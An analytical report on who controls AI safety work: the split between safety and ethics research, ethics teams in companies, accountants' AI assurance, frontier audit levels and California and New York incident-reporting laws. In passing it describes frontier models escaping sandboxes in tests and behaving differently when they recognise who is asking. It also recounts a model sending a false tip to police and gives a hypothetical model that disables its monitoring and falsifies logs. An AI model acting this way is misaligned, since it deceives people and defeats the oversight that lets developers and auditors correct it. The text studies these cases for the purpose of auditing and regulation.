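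The complaint about diversion is hard to test. Roytburg and Miller's own collection contains slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874), so ethics research has not disappeared. But two of the conferences they searched specialise in ethics, and the count leaves out the preprints in which safety researchers publish much of their work. The count also doesn't measure funding. One governance researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* remarked after a joint conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

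One of the ethicists' objections is no longer convincing when applied to frontier models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work arguing that fears of losing control assume a competence that deployed systems often lack. Many cheap systems that sort job applicants or flag suspicious benefit claims still lack it, but some frontier models have escaped from weak sandboxes in government tests.

### Do the two fields work together?

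To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general conferences on machine learning or language technology, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. A paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total from both lists, so a paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and one with only ethics keywords scored 0. Only 9.5% of papers scored in between.

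They scored authors in the same way and studied the 4,564 who had at least two papers in the collection. Their main measure was homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp, and it was 83.1%.

That figure must include people with a mixed record, who made up 51% of the authors studied, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. Somebody with only pure safety papers and somebody with only pure ethics papers cannot have written a paper together, so among such people the share would be 100%. A joint paper also counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, which makes co-authors look alike. However, a single keyword from the other list makes a paper "mixed", so far fewer than 51% of these authors may really work in both fields.

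Another result is easier to trust. A safety author can reach 16.9% of ethics authors within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random. This suggests a real but not enormous gap between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration is therefore a general feature of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific people with many partners link most groups.

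Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers in AI ethics and AI safety treat each other's ideas. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. An AI model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement (how seriously it discusses the other field's positions) and for integration (how far it combines the two fields' concerns). They used the scores to sort the 3,536 papers with full text available into four groups.

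| Form of engagement | What the paper does with the other field | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores it or mentions it in passing | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Connects its concerns with the paper's own, without examining its positions | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Examines its positions and works towards a shared problem or method | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Examines its positions mainly to reject them | 32 |

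Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot detect refusal. Researchers writing about how to classify blurry images have no particular reason to discuss labour conditions, so ordinary specialisation probably explains much of the 95.4%.

The remaining 163 papers are more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to build bridges. This may reflect the two groups' positions as much as their temperaments, since people who think an established term excludes them have to attack it, while people it already includes can more easily be generous. The numbers are small and depend on the AI model's judgement. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model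 only moderately. Agreement rose after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

About three-quarters of the engaged papers in each field dealt with the quality of evidence for claims about safety. Ethicists complain that benchmark designers often don't define what their benchmarks measure, and safety researchers complain that a probe meant to detect truthfulness may detect only the word "not". The two fields could probably work together most easily on this subject.

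### What the researchers think of each other's methods

*Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Of those surveyed, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical, 25 as governance and 10 as normative, meaning work on values and principles.

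Participants read four scenarios, including one about people losing skills and one about human extinction, and rated how useful various methods would be. Some methods involved human subjects, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For serious, current risks, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods with human subjects 0.74 points higher on average than the others. Technical researchers also rated them higher, but the gap was 0.32 points smaller, a statistically significant difference. For serious future risks, the study's estimates imply that technical researchers saw almost no advantage in methods with human subjects.

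Technical researchers also collaborated outside their discipline less than the other groups did. Yet every group wanted to do more research with human subjects than it was doing, and lack of time was the most commonly felt obstacle. Cost was another obstacle. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss such work as "woman" research.

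The study probably understates the divide, because the interviewees volunteered and people who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are likely to be more open to the other side than those who stay away. About 70% of the participants were academics, so the study provides less evidence about the companies that employ many of the leading safety researchers. Its authors all do research with human subjects and therefore have an interest in how such research is regarded.

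### Auditing began with fairness research

Ethicists have had more success spreading their methods than changing the term. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems had error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found this gap, which an average score would have hidden, by building a more balanced set of photographs and comparing error rates between groups.

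In much of what people now call algorithmic auditing, an outsider chooses groups that a system might treat differently, runs the same test on each and publishes the difference in results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count auditing among the main contributions of ethics research, along with datasheets and model cards. Datasheets record where a dataset came from, and model cards describe what a model is for and how well it works for different people. Frontier developers now publish similar documents about their own models, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software.

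Audits are much better at exposing problems than at getting them fixed. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that clients or employers did not carry out. Fairness auditors also have no agreed pass mark, because people disagree about which kinds of equality matter and how large a gap is acceptable.

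### Ethicists inside companies

Several large technology companies created ethics jobs in the late 2010s. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics as part of their job, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all said their roles existed largely because of outside pressure, which had grown after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns.

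These "ethics owners" struggled to establish where their work belonged, because legal, policy, safety, research and product staff all had related duties. They also lacked the established practices and measures that colleagues who "owned" security could rely on. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) describes six tensions in the ethics owner's job. For example, a company has data about its users but little about other people its product affects. Harms also depend heavily on context, while technology companies want solutions they can apply everywhere.

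Ali and colleagues later interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Coworkers of the ethics staff were usually friendly and often keen to help, but product managers controlled the time and money and had launch dates to meet. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the launch.

Companies also rewarded people for meeting numerical targets. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the product down would cost less than leaving it alone, and never saw anyone find it. When ethicists recommended tools that compare a model's performance across groups, engineers asked whether they needed 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. Frequent reorganisations, which gave the intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the friendships ethicists relied on to get anything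 done.

The interviews are better evidence of how the work fails than of how often it fails. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or other worries about speaking. They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### The cuts, and what replaced the jobs

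In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed Rumman Chowdhury, the head of its machine-learning ethics team, and all but one of the team's 18 members, according to a report carried by Prasashan. Chowdhury said that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". The following March, Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team. The team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, but Microsoft had since moved many of them elsewhere, according to Mackie's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023).

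Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* cites an estimate that cuts at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter affected dozens of ethics staff, among tens of thousands of layoffs. These totals don't show that the companies singled out ethicists.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, but cut the jobs of ethicists who had helped product teams apply its AI principles. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), it said its product teams now had people "accountable for ensuring we put our A.I. principles into practice". This arrangement resembles the settlement Abbott describes in which one group keeps the theory and another does the daily work.

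More recent reports on jobs seem to conflict. The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category* (2025) describes a British consultant, Lisa Talia Moretti, who found in October 2024 that work in the field had collapsed. Onrec's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise* reports that the share of AI job advertisements mentioning responsible AI rose from nearly zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025, averaged across 22 countries. Higher Ed Dive, citing a 2025 study, reported in 2026 that more than 100,000 jobs a year call for expertise in AI ethics.

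These figures are compatible if employers increasingly want people they hire for other jobs to know some ethics. An advertisement for a compliance manager, for example, can mention responsible AI without creating a job for an ethicist. Lawyers and auditors could also reasonably claim the work that Higher Ed Dive describes an AI ethicist doing. The ethicist checks that an employer's use of AI follows the law and the organisation's code of conduct, and may audit AI tools using guidance from a professional body for internal auditors.

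### Why winning the language was not enough

Abbott's distinction between public opinion and the workplace helps explain the ethicists' position. Scandals made the public care about biased and intrusive technology, and companies responded with statements of principle. But a company can promise fairness without giving anyone the authority to stop an unfair product. Governments can do much the same. Data & Society notes that NIST called AI systems "inherently socio-technical" in 2023, and that in January 2024 the British government said its new AI Safety Institute would help build "sociotechnical infrastructure". In February 2025 the government dropped bias from the institute's remit.

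Ethicists inside companies had to persuade the people who controlled the schedule, and the most effective way to do so may have weakened their own claim to the work. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product". Others built automated tools that engineers could use with little effort. Both tactics probably prevented some harm. They also made ethics look like an ordinary part of product development that product teams could handle themselves, and librarians lost cataloguing in much the same way.

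Ethicists also had no licence or law to protect their role, so an employer could quickly abolish it. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies where every new product needed an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. They mostly liked this system, and several others envied the formal checks that privacy and security staff already had. Many hoped regulation would force executives to take their work seriously, especially if it came with fines. But some feared badly designed rules could create new harms, for instance by making every platform collect data on its users' race or sex to prove that it treats them equally.

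## Why do accountants and other auditors say that checking AI belongs to them?

Accountants have a licence, disciplinary bodies, and laws that require public companies to buy audits, all of which the ethicists lacked. They say that checking other people's claims is a separate skill, which they have used for decades on insurers, warehouses and data centres that few accountants could run. They don't claim to know more about AI than the people who build it. In Abbott's terms, their skill in checking claims is their abstract knowledge.

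### How an assurance engagement works

Suppose an AI company claims that a member of staff approves every test in which a model can send information to a live website. A CPA firm that agrees to give assurance on this claim starts with the criteria, the standards against which it will judge the claim. Someone has to specify who may approve a test, when, and after seeing what. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and CPA Canada published a joint paper on AI assurance in July 2025. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the paper says criteria should be relevant, neutral, measurable, complete and understandable. "Our testing is responsible" would not meet these requirements, because two auditors could read the same records and disagree.

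The parties also choose a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion that the claim is right in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest that the claim is wrong.

Next comes the evidence. The auditor compares the company's test logs with its approval records and looks hardest where a mistake would matter most. Checking every record by hand usually costs too much, so auditors take samples. If 5% of the tests had no approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* tests would miss all of them is about 0.95ⁿ. With 59 tests, this falls just below 5%:

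0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If an auditor samples 59 tests and finds that staff approved all of them, the auditor can be about 95% confident that staff approved at least 95% of all the tests. That may be enough for invoices, but if the company runs 10,000 tests a month, nearly 500 could still lack approval, and any one of those could cause serious harm. An auditor could check all 10,000 by computer if the records were complete, but someone who skipped the approval may also have failed to record the test.

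The auditor must be independent of the client, in fact and in appearance. A CPA firm cannot own shares in the client, take a fee that depends on the result, or do management's job of designing the controls it will later check. At the end, the firm signs a report that gives a clean opinion, a qualified one that names exceptions, or an adverse one. It can also disclaim an opinion if it could not get enough evidence to form one.

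Accountants also have their own work checked. Other CPAs review an American firm's assurance work, typically every three years, and state boards can take away its licence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects audits of public companies. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports that PCAOB inspections found significantly fewer audits with too little evidence in 2025 than in 2024. But these inspections cover financial audits, so anyone relying on a CPA's report about AI depends mainly on the profession's reviews of itself.

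Auditors also have reason to be careful because they can be held liable, mostly to their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on badly audited accounts could not recover damages for the auditors' negligence alone. Courts in some states have since made it easier for third parties to recover. Even so, a third party harmed by an audited AI model would probably find it hard to sue the auditor.

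### What the accountants say

The AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, made the case to its own readers in November 2025. In *A new frontier*, staff writer Jamie Roessner concedes that CPAs aren't the only people who could audit AI. CPAs offer a licence, independence and standards that have "gone through due process", as Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA puts it. Kostelec expects CPAs to concentrate on governance at companies that use AI systems, and to examine the systems' performance mainly at the companies that develop them.

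The article also reports uncertainty about what to call the work. Danielle Supkis Cheek, a CPA at the accounting software company Caseware, prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", which people may confuse with using AI to audit accounts. In some places, regulation gives accountants exclusive use of the word "assurance", which is easier to obtain than exclusive rights to the work. Caseware therefore calls its own product an "evaluation report".

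CPA Canada presented the joint paper more confidently in its press release, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). The release calls accountants "a regulated profession grounded in trust", but also says that many CPA firms are still only exploring AI assurance. Accountants cite public distrust as evidence of demand. *The trust problem with AI*, from CPABC, the profession's body in British Columbia, reports that only 34% of Canadians surveyed were somewhat willing to trust AI systems' outputs. That figure doesn't show that an accountant's report would make them more willing.

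The accountants' best evidence is System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. In a SOC 2 examination, a CPA tests a company's controls over the security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy of its systems. Like AI, information security was not traditionally accountants' work, but business customers now routinely ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. A comment letter to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, cites these reports as proof that CPAs can evaluate cybersecurity risks. The AICPA is still refining SOC 2. It has issued guidance to help peer reviewers spot risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a consultation in October on changing the criteria.

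The joint paper acknowledges that AI assurance has no equally settled criteria. Auditors can use NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but they have to adapt both. Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY observes that a system for booking holidays and one for heart surgery need very different levels of precision. The paper proposes letting the company under examination, or whoever hires the auditor, select the criteria. Supkis Cheek calls a similar process "scope negotiation". A company that chooses an easy test can then get a clean opinion even from an independent auditor. Khlaaf and Myers West made much the same complaint about developers who set their own safety targets.

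AI systems are also difficult to audit because they change. A financial audit covers a year that has ended, but a developer may alter its model the day after the auditor leaves. The joint paper suggests examining controls over a period of perhaps six months or a year. This works better for a stable procedure, such as approving updates, than for the behaviour of a model that the developer replaces every few months.

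### A partnership with an insurer

In October 2026 the AICPA joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which had the technical tests it lacked, to offer what the partners call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines the SOC 2 examination, contributed by CPAs, with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, which has its own certificate and requires technical tests and quarterly retests. The partners are piloting the combined offering and expect to launch it fully in early 2027.

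KPMG (2026) says that its internal AI platform went through more than 900 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certification in August, including attempts to plant hidden instructions in its inputs and to make it invent facts. An ordinary SOC 2 examination would not require such tests. But companies can meet some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and social harm with documents alone, so the certificate rests partly on tested behaviour and partly on promises.

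AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer loses money when an agent it covers causes an expensive accident, so it has more reason to want tests that work than an auditor paid by the client does. This incentive is weaker for disasters that cost more than the policy pays out or that harm people who can't claim, and it competes with AIUC's interest in selling certificates.

In Abbott's terms, the arrangement is a division of labour between accountants and AI testers, though it leaves room for firms that can do both jobs. Schellman, one of the 50 largest American CPA firms, specialises in technology and was the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1. Its chief executive, Avani Desai, complained in a Fortune article that the White House's September accord with AI companies calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies.

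Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, accepts a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers could easily take the report for a general endorsement. Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work. These rules are sensible, but CPA firms already work this way, and a small group of AI researchers would find the rules much more costly to adopt. Desai acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

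### A different kind of auditor

Other people who want AI audits start from the technical work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with deep access to confidential information check frontier developers' claims and practices. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate models and could expect to get some of the auditing work.

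Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer might submit its well-behaved public chatbot while staff use a riskier model internally, or change the chatbot's filters after the audit. Two components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, and a company with a secure public product may leave its model weights poorly protected. They call these "abstraction errors". A SOC 2 report can be vulnerable to the same errors, since it covers only the systems that management includes in its description.

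Instead of the accountants' two levels of assurance, they propose four.

| Level | Length | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
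| 3: high | Several years | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues admit that the cost estimates are rough. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

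The lowest level shows how differently the two groups use the word "audit". A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues accept that this would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but they include it because it is better than self-assessment. They cite METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports as an early example. An accountant could reasonably object that the public will assume "audit" means much more. The highest level, though, is far stricter than ordinary accounting practice. Level 4 auditors would work as if they were verifying an arms treaty, making unannounced inspections and testing hardware for tampering.

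No single profession has all the skills needed to audit AI. Brundage and colleagues want expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. A lead auditor could hire subcontractors or form a consortium, but would be responsible for the whole result. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the AICPA's new partner AIUC, name accounting firms, law firms and security testers among the possible providers. The groups can therefore cooperate, and their main disagreement is about who should be in charge.

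### What each group says the other lacks

Accountants say that their rivals lack rigour and are not subject to professional discipline. The joint paper warns that technology consultancies and internal audit teams sell "assurance" without necessarily following the standards that bind CPAs. An AI evaluator may have no prescribed way to document evidence, no outside reviewer and no professional licence that could be revoked. This criticism is largely fair, although evaluators have begun to write standards, such as AEF-1, which covers conflicts of interest, access and the evaluator's freedom to choose methods.

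Evaluators reply that good procedure cannot replace knowledge of the subject. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role they don't understand. Chiodo also warns that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and says auditors mainly need access to people. An accountant might agree about the need for access to people, since interviewing staff is ordinary audit work.

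AI models may behave differently when an auditor is testing them, a problem accountants rarely meet when they check inventory. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models answered the same tasks somewhat differently depending on who seemed to be asking, and were more cautious with people they took for AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but the written reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the person. An auditor who doesn't know this could test a model carefully, document everything and still get a misleading answer.

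Accountants usually reply that they can put specialists on the team. CPAs already have to make sure the necessary expertise is available before they accept a job, and the joint paper says some CPA-led teams will probably need data scientists or AI engineers. Financial auditors have long worked this way with actuaries, who estimate what a pension fund will owe.

But AI specialists cannot easily qualify to sign audit opinions. Jack Castonguay, a CPA who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, attributes this to state course requirements in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Focused Accounting Is Hindered by State CPA Licensing Laws* (2026). New York requires 33 semester hours of accounting courses, 18 of them advanced, and another 36 hours of business courses, which together fill more than half of an ordinary 120-hour bachelor's degree. Even a brilliant AI engineer who learned American accounting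 rules on the job could not sign an audit opinion. Thirty-one states have cut the total education they require from 150 hours to 120, but many left the accounting content unchanged, which gives students less room for computer science. In Australia, by contrast, the four biggest firms hire people with AI backgrounds and teach them accounting fundamentals.

Castonguay mainly discusses accountants who use AI in financial audits. The rule fits audits of AI itself less well, because the person with 33 hours of accounting signs a conclusion that depends on the engineer's judgement. This is subordination in Abbott's sense, with the less knowledgeable group in charge. The arrangement could still work if the signatory knows enough to challenge the engineer. But AI evaluators do not yet agree on their methods, whereas an actuary's estimate rests on established ones that an auditor can learn to question.

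Large accounting firms seem to have an advantage in independence. Losing one AI client would hardly affect a global firm's revenue. Regulators elsewhere have treated a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist that audited only frontier companies would need ten clients paying equal fees to keep each at 10%, and barely that many frontier companies exist. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

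Enron shows why such a limit is not enough. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million for auditing and consulting. This was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it was enormous for the partners and the Houston office that handled the account. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also ban lead auditors from owning shares in the client, require waiting periods for people who move between auditor and client, and limit the sale of consulting to audit clients. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

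### Two earlier attempts to expand

Auditors have tried to move into many new fields. *Cataloguing the Marketplace of New Assurance Service Areas* (2021) identified 33 kinds of assurance service beyond the audit of financial statements. Online shopping and sustainability reports are useful precedents for AI, because accountants entered both with the same argument about trust.

In 1997 the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart launched WebTrust, a seal that an online shop could display after a CPA had examined its business practices, handling of transactions and protection of customers' information. The accountant had to return at least every three months, much like the testers in the new AIUC scheme. Few shops wanted the seal. Around 2001, a few dozen sites displayed it, while more than a thousand had one from TRUSTe, a privacy organisation whose cheaper scheme relied heavily on companies' own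 assessments. Shoppers had little reason to associate accountants with safe websites, and well-known shops could rely on their own reputations.

Accountants failed to win the public over to WebTrust, but it survived because a few powerful companies insisted on audits. Web browsers rely on certificate authorities to vouch for the identity of websites. Browser makers require these authorities to pass regular audits, and they accept a version of WebTrust as one way to do so. SOC 2 also spread because large customers asked for it. AI assurance has a good chance of spreading the same way among businesses that buy AI agents. It is less likely to do so for catastrophic risks, since most of the people in danger are not the developer's customers and cannot refuse to sign a contract.

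Accountants who checked sustainability reports faced competition from engineering and consulting firms, which knew the subject better, already measured emissions and had their own verification standards. The International Federation of Accountants examined 1,400 large companies across 22 jurisdictions and found that accounting firms and their affiliates did 63% of the sustainability assurance for 2019. Their share fell to 57% for 2021, although more companies were buying assurance.

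Accountants had a much smaller share in the United States. In a 2021 count by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, 47% of S&P 500 companies had assurance from an engineering or consulting firm and only 6% from a public company auditor. Both organisations speak for accountants, so they had no reason to understate the profession's share.

Law probably explains part of the difference between countries. American companies could hire anyone, whereas the European Union's 2022 directive on sustainability reporting gave the work to statutory auditors and let member states admit other independent providers. American accountants are still preparing for a bigger role, and the AICPA has proposed new standards for assurance on sustainability information. The precedent suggests that a CPA licence won't be enough to win frontier AI audits from technical specialists in an open market.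 But neither share shows which group did better work. Companies may have chosen engineers for their knowledge, or because they charged less and examined less.

### Checking the paperwork

The most influential criticism of the spread of auditing is *The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. Power described how audits in Britain had moved from company accounts into hospitals, universities and environmental management. The auditors often could not judge the medicine or the teaching, so they examined the systems managers used to control that work, which Power called the "control of control". Organisations responded by producing the records auditors wanted to see.

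Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, which carries on as before. Or the audit may make the work worse, because people neglect whatever the auditors cannot measure. In either case, outsiders feel reassured whether or not the danger has fallen.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police illustrates Power's point. Anthropic's list of forbidden acts left out forms, so an auditor who tested whether the model had obeyed the list might have given a clean opinion. Finding the omission required someone to imagine what a model could do on a stranger's website.

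The audits that browser makers require have failed in a similar way. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had passed its audits under a European alternative to WebTrust before a hacker broke into its systems in 2011 and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Investigators found outdated software on its public servers, a weak administrator password and no antivirus protection on the servers they examined. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it soon went bankrupt.

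Technical testing partly answers Power, because a tester who gets an agent to leak data has found a danger rather than a gap in a file. But tests can become a formality too. If every certificate depends on the same 900 tests, developers will train their agents to pass them. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors keep their tests secret, choose their own measures and follow up anything suspicious. That would make audits harder to game but also harder to compare, and a developer could shop around for a lenient auditor.

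To prevent that, Brundage and colleagues want a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. Power noticed that people tend to respond to failed audits by demanding more auditing, and this proposal adds another layer. That layer would help only if the inspectors sometimes repeated the tests themselves, as Brundage and colleagues suggest they might. Power's book is mainly interpretation and does not measure how often audits miss serious risks, so it supports asking what an auditor did besides reading documents more than it supports giving up on auditing AI.

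## How do lawyers and privacy officers come to hold the work inside firms?

Accountants still have to persuade AI companies to hire them, but lawyers and privacy officers already work there. They seldom claim to know how to make a model safe. They get safety work because, when a legislature creates a duty, the company needs someone to work out what the law requires, and that person often ends up running the compliance procedure.

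Two state laws show how the legal profession gained this work without having to lead a campaign for it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, none of which represents lawyers.

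### From a statute to a procedure

The California and New York laws both cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and both put the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted California's revenue threshold in a March 2026 amendment that also cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final version of New York's law also omits whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

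| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | Large developers must publish one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
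| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

Under SB 53 the framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it then applies and how it secures model weights. The company chooses its own thresholds, but it must follow the framework once it is published. A policy that researchers wrote as a statement of intent becomes a list of promises, and breaking one can cost the company up to $1 million. A lawyer will want to know whether "we test every model before release" includes minor updates. Compliance staff then have to give each promise an owner, a deadline and a record, such as a form that the evaluation team must complete before a release.

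Incident reports involve more interpretation. Suppose an engineer finds that a model used inside the company has switched off part of its monitoring and written a false log entry to hide this. SB 53 counts such deception as a critical safety incident if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An alignment specialist can investigate whether the model meant to deceive anyone. But whether the risk increased "materially" is a legal question as well as a scientific one, so the discovery soon reaches the legal department. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police probably would not have qualified, because the model deceived the police, not its developer, and nobody was hurt.

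A New York incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Explaining why an event qualifies is essentially making a legal argument. The deadlines also need interpretation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes California's 15 days as running from discovery and New York's 72 hours as running from the company's determination that an incident occurred. On that reading, a company could spend a week deciding whether it had an incident and still report on time in New York. The company therefore needs an internal rule on who makes the determination and how quickly, and a lawyer is likely to write it.

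In Abbott's terms, the statute supplies the categories for diagnosis, the lawyer does the inference, and the compliance procedure is the treatment. Lawyers will probably have more inference to do in New York, because the new state office can write further rules, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the text was final, outside lawyers at five large firms were already giving advice on the proposed amendments, which Cybersecurity Law Report collected in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

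### Who leads AI governance in ordinary companies?

Most companies buy or adapt AI, perhaps to screen job applicants or answer customers. They do not build frontier models and have no duties under either law. At these companies, "AI governance" means knowing where the company uses AI, setting rules for that use, and complying with laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection.

In spring 2024, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories about AI governance. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) gives the share of organisations in which each department had primary responsibility for this work. The IAPP also asked, "Which organizational functions have or will have additional responsibility for AI governance?", and respondents could name several.

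| Department | Primary responsibility | Additional responsibility, now or later |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 57% |
| Legal (with compliance, in the first column) | 22% | 55% |
| IT | 17% | 52% |
| Data governance | 10% | 44% |
| Ethics (with compliance, in the first column) | 6% | 35% |
| Security | 5% | 53% |

Security teams share the work almost as often as privacy teams but rarely lead it. Lawyers also have influence beyond the departments they run. The IAPP found that AI governance reported to the general counsel or head of legal in 23% of cases, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%.

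The sample favours the privacy profession. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". A survey of security managers would probably give security a larger share. The figures also predate both state laws, and the IAPP has surveyed its members twice since then.

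The IAPP goes further and recommends that privacy teams or ethics and compliance teams lead the work. In its survey, 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the EU's AI Act where privacy led and 74% where ethics and compliance led, against 36% where IT led. But the survey measured confidence, not compliance, and many respondents may have been rating their own department. The IAPP also sells a certificate in AI governance, so it gains if employers follow its advice.

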